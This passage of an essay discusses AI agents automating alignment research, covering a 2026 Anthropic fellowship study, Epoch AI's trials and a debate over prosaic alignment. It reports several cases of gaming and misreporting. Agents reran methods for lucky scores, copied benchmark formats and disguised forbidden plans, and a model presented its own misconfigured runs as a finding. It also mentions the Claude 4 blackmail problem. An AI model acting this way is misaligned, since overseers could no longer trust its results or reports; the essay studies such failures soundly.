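AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the coding that took ten weeks in this section's opening example already takes less time. AI agents can also run whole experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study for Anthropic's fellowship, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude to work on ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

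Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen. The agents could read one another's results, but could not see the test questions or an extra benchmark that Chen and colleagues withheld.

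The best methods reduced all ten faults, did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark every time, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the trained models became slightly worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, and the check was too coarse to reject a drop of that size.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours.

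The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, which favours methods that scored well by luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' method was only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

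Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which is some evidence against the view that human ideas are the bottleneck. On problems this well defined, the agents seem to need little guidance on method from experienced people.

People still defined the problem. They chose the faults, inspected the benchmarks by hand, and had to provide several benchmarks for each fault, because methods that the agents developed against only one did not generalise. They also had to guard against cheating, which a monitor found in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a lucky score. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Engineers who can build tests that are hard to game may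 now be more useful than those who can run experiments quickly.

Anthropic also tried the method on one of its own leading models, using an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, worked on it for about 60 hours and tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full procedure. Nobody tested whether the gain would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

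The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an earlier experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on getting a strong model to learn from a weaker teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The agents beat a human team on the experimental task, but the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the approach in production.

Agents do worse when the task is open-ended. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that they were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that called for judgment. One of the two, GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22%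 of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Newer models still had the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A research lead who used them would do much less coding but would still have to choose the question and catch the mistakes.

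### Would AI agents choose the easy problems too?

Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these with eliciting latent knowledge (Alice's problem in Wentworth's story), for which people may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Such a problem provides no score for an AI agent to improve its work against, so in this respect AI labour favours measurable tasks even more strongly than human newcomers do.

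The agents also favoured familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from one well-known paper. On power-seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. People who read the same literature might have converged too, but agents can fill a field with variations on one idea much faster.

This tendency can be changed. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas for the same faults, without scoring lower on the benchmark. In a broader audit, the novel method was much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring originality widens the search for methods but doesn't change the problem they are meant to solve.

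Agents also lack one of the human reasons for avoiding hard problems because, unlike Alice, they have no career to protect. At $4 an hour, an agent could work on a foundational problem day and night for a year for about $35,000. Some theoretical work may suit agents well, since anyone can check a proof of a precisely stated conjecture. But foundational problems often lack a precise statement, and finding one is much of the work.

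Someone would also have to read what the agents wrote. Each of the 1,601 methods came with a short paper, and a research lead who spent half an hour on each would need 20 weeks of full-time work to read them all. In the study, a benchmark score was enough to sort most of the methods, so people had to look closely at only a few. Without a score, there would be too few supervisors for thousands of theoretical essays, as there would be for hundreds of new engineers. The models judge their own work too poorly to do all the sorting themselves yet.

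Computing power may also become a tighter limit. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to measure them. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

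### Does work on current models speed up the companies?

Some people think engineers would do harm if they sped up alignment research. In November 2026, alignment researchers were arguing about "prosaic" alignment, the aligning of AI systems built with current methods. Halberstadt summarises both sides.

The critics say these techniques are unlikely to work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Since a company has to align a model to some degree before releasing it, the work lets companies move faster without reducing the eventual danger. It also reduces the chance of an early, alarming failure that might persuade people to pause AI research.

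The defenders reply that researchers are learning a lot about alignment, some of which may carry over to superintelligence. They say the work should at least let people safely use models a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that those models could then help with the harder research.

Both sides can use Anthropic's experience with Claude. The company has applied the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so the work improves its products. But an assessment during the training of the Claude 4 models found the blackmail problem, and Anthropic did not delay their release, so solving the problem earlier would probably not have brought the release forward. This single case does not refute the critics, because a company might delay a model that had a more dangerous fault or that customers refused to use.

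The defenders' hope is easier to test for the next generation of models than for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who moved from MIRI to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Someone can accept everything Kutasov and colleagues report and still think, as the critics do, that it is little evidence about the systems that matter most. The experiment with Sonnet 5 supports the defenders to some extent, because a weaker model did useful alignment work on a stronger one. It also helps the critics, because a company that can align a model in 60 hours has less reason to slow down.

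Halberstadt considers the debate relevant to independent researchers choosing a direction, but thinks it is a poor reason to refuse an alignment job at a leading company. Plenty of talented engineers want to work there, so if someone who worries about human extinction turns a job down, an equally good engineer who does not will take it, and will be more inclined to patch the current model than to look for methods that might last. An insider can also influence decisions and resign publicly if the company crosses a line, so he recommends announcing such lines before joining.

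The commenter who thought good candidates were scarce drew the opposite conclusion, that if an equally good replacement is available, the worried engineer is free to do something else, such as join METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that also has trouble finding people. Halberstadt replied that he was writing for people whose alternative, like his own, was an ordinary programming job, and that anyone who could do theoretical alignment work outside the companies should do that instead.

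Whether more engineers would help depends partly on how easily companies can find equally good candidates. If replacements are as plentiful as Halberstadt believes, another applicant to a leading company would mostly do work that someone else would have done, so an influx would speed up neither its safety research nor its releases. If the commenter is right that strong candidates are scarce, an excellent engineer would add to the research and to whatever help it gives the company in releasing its next model.
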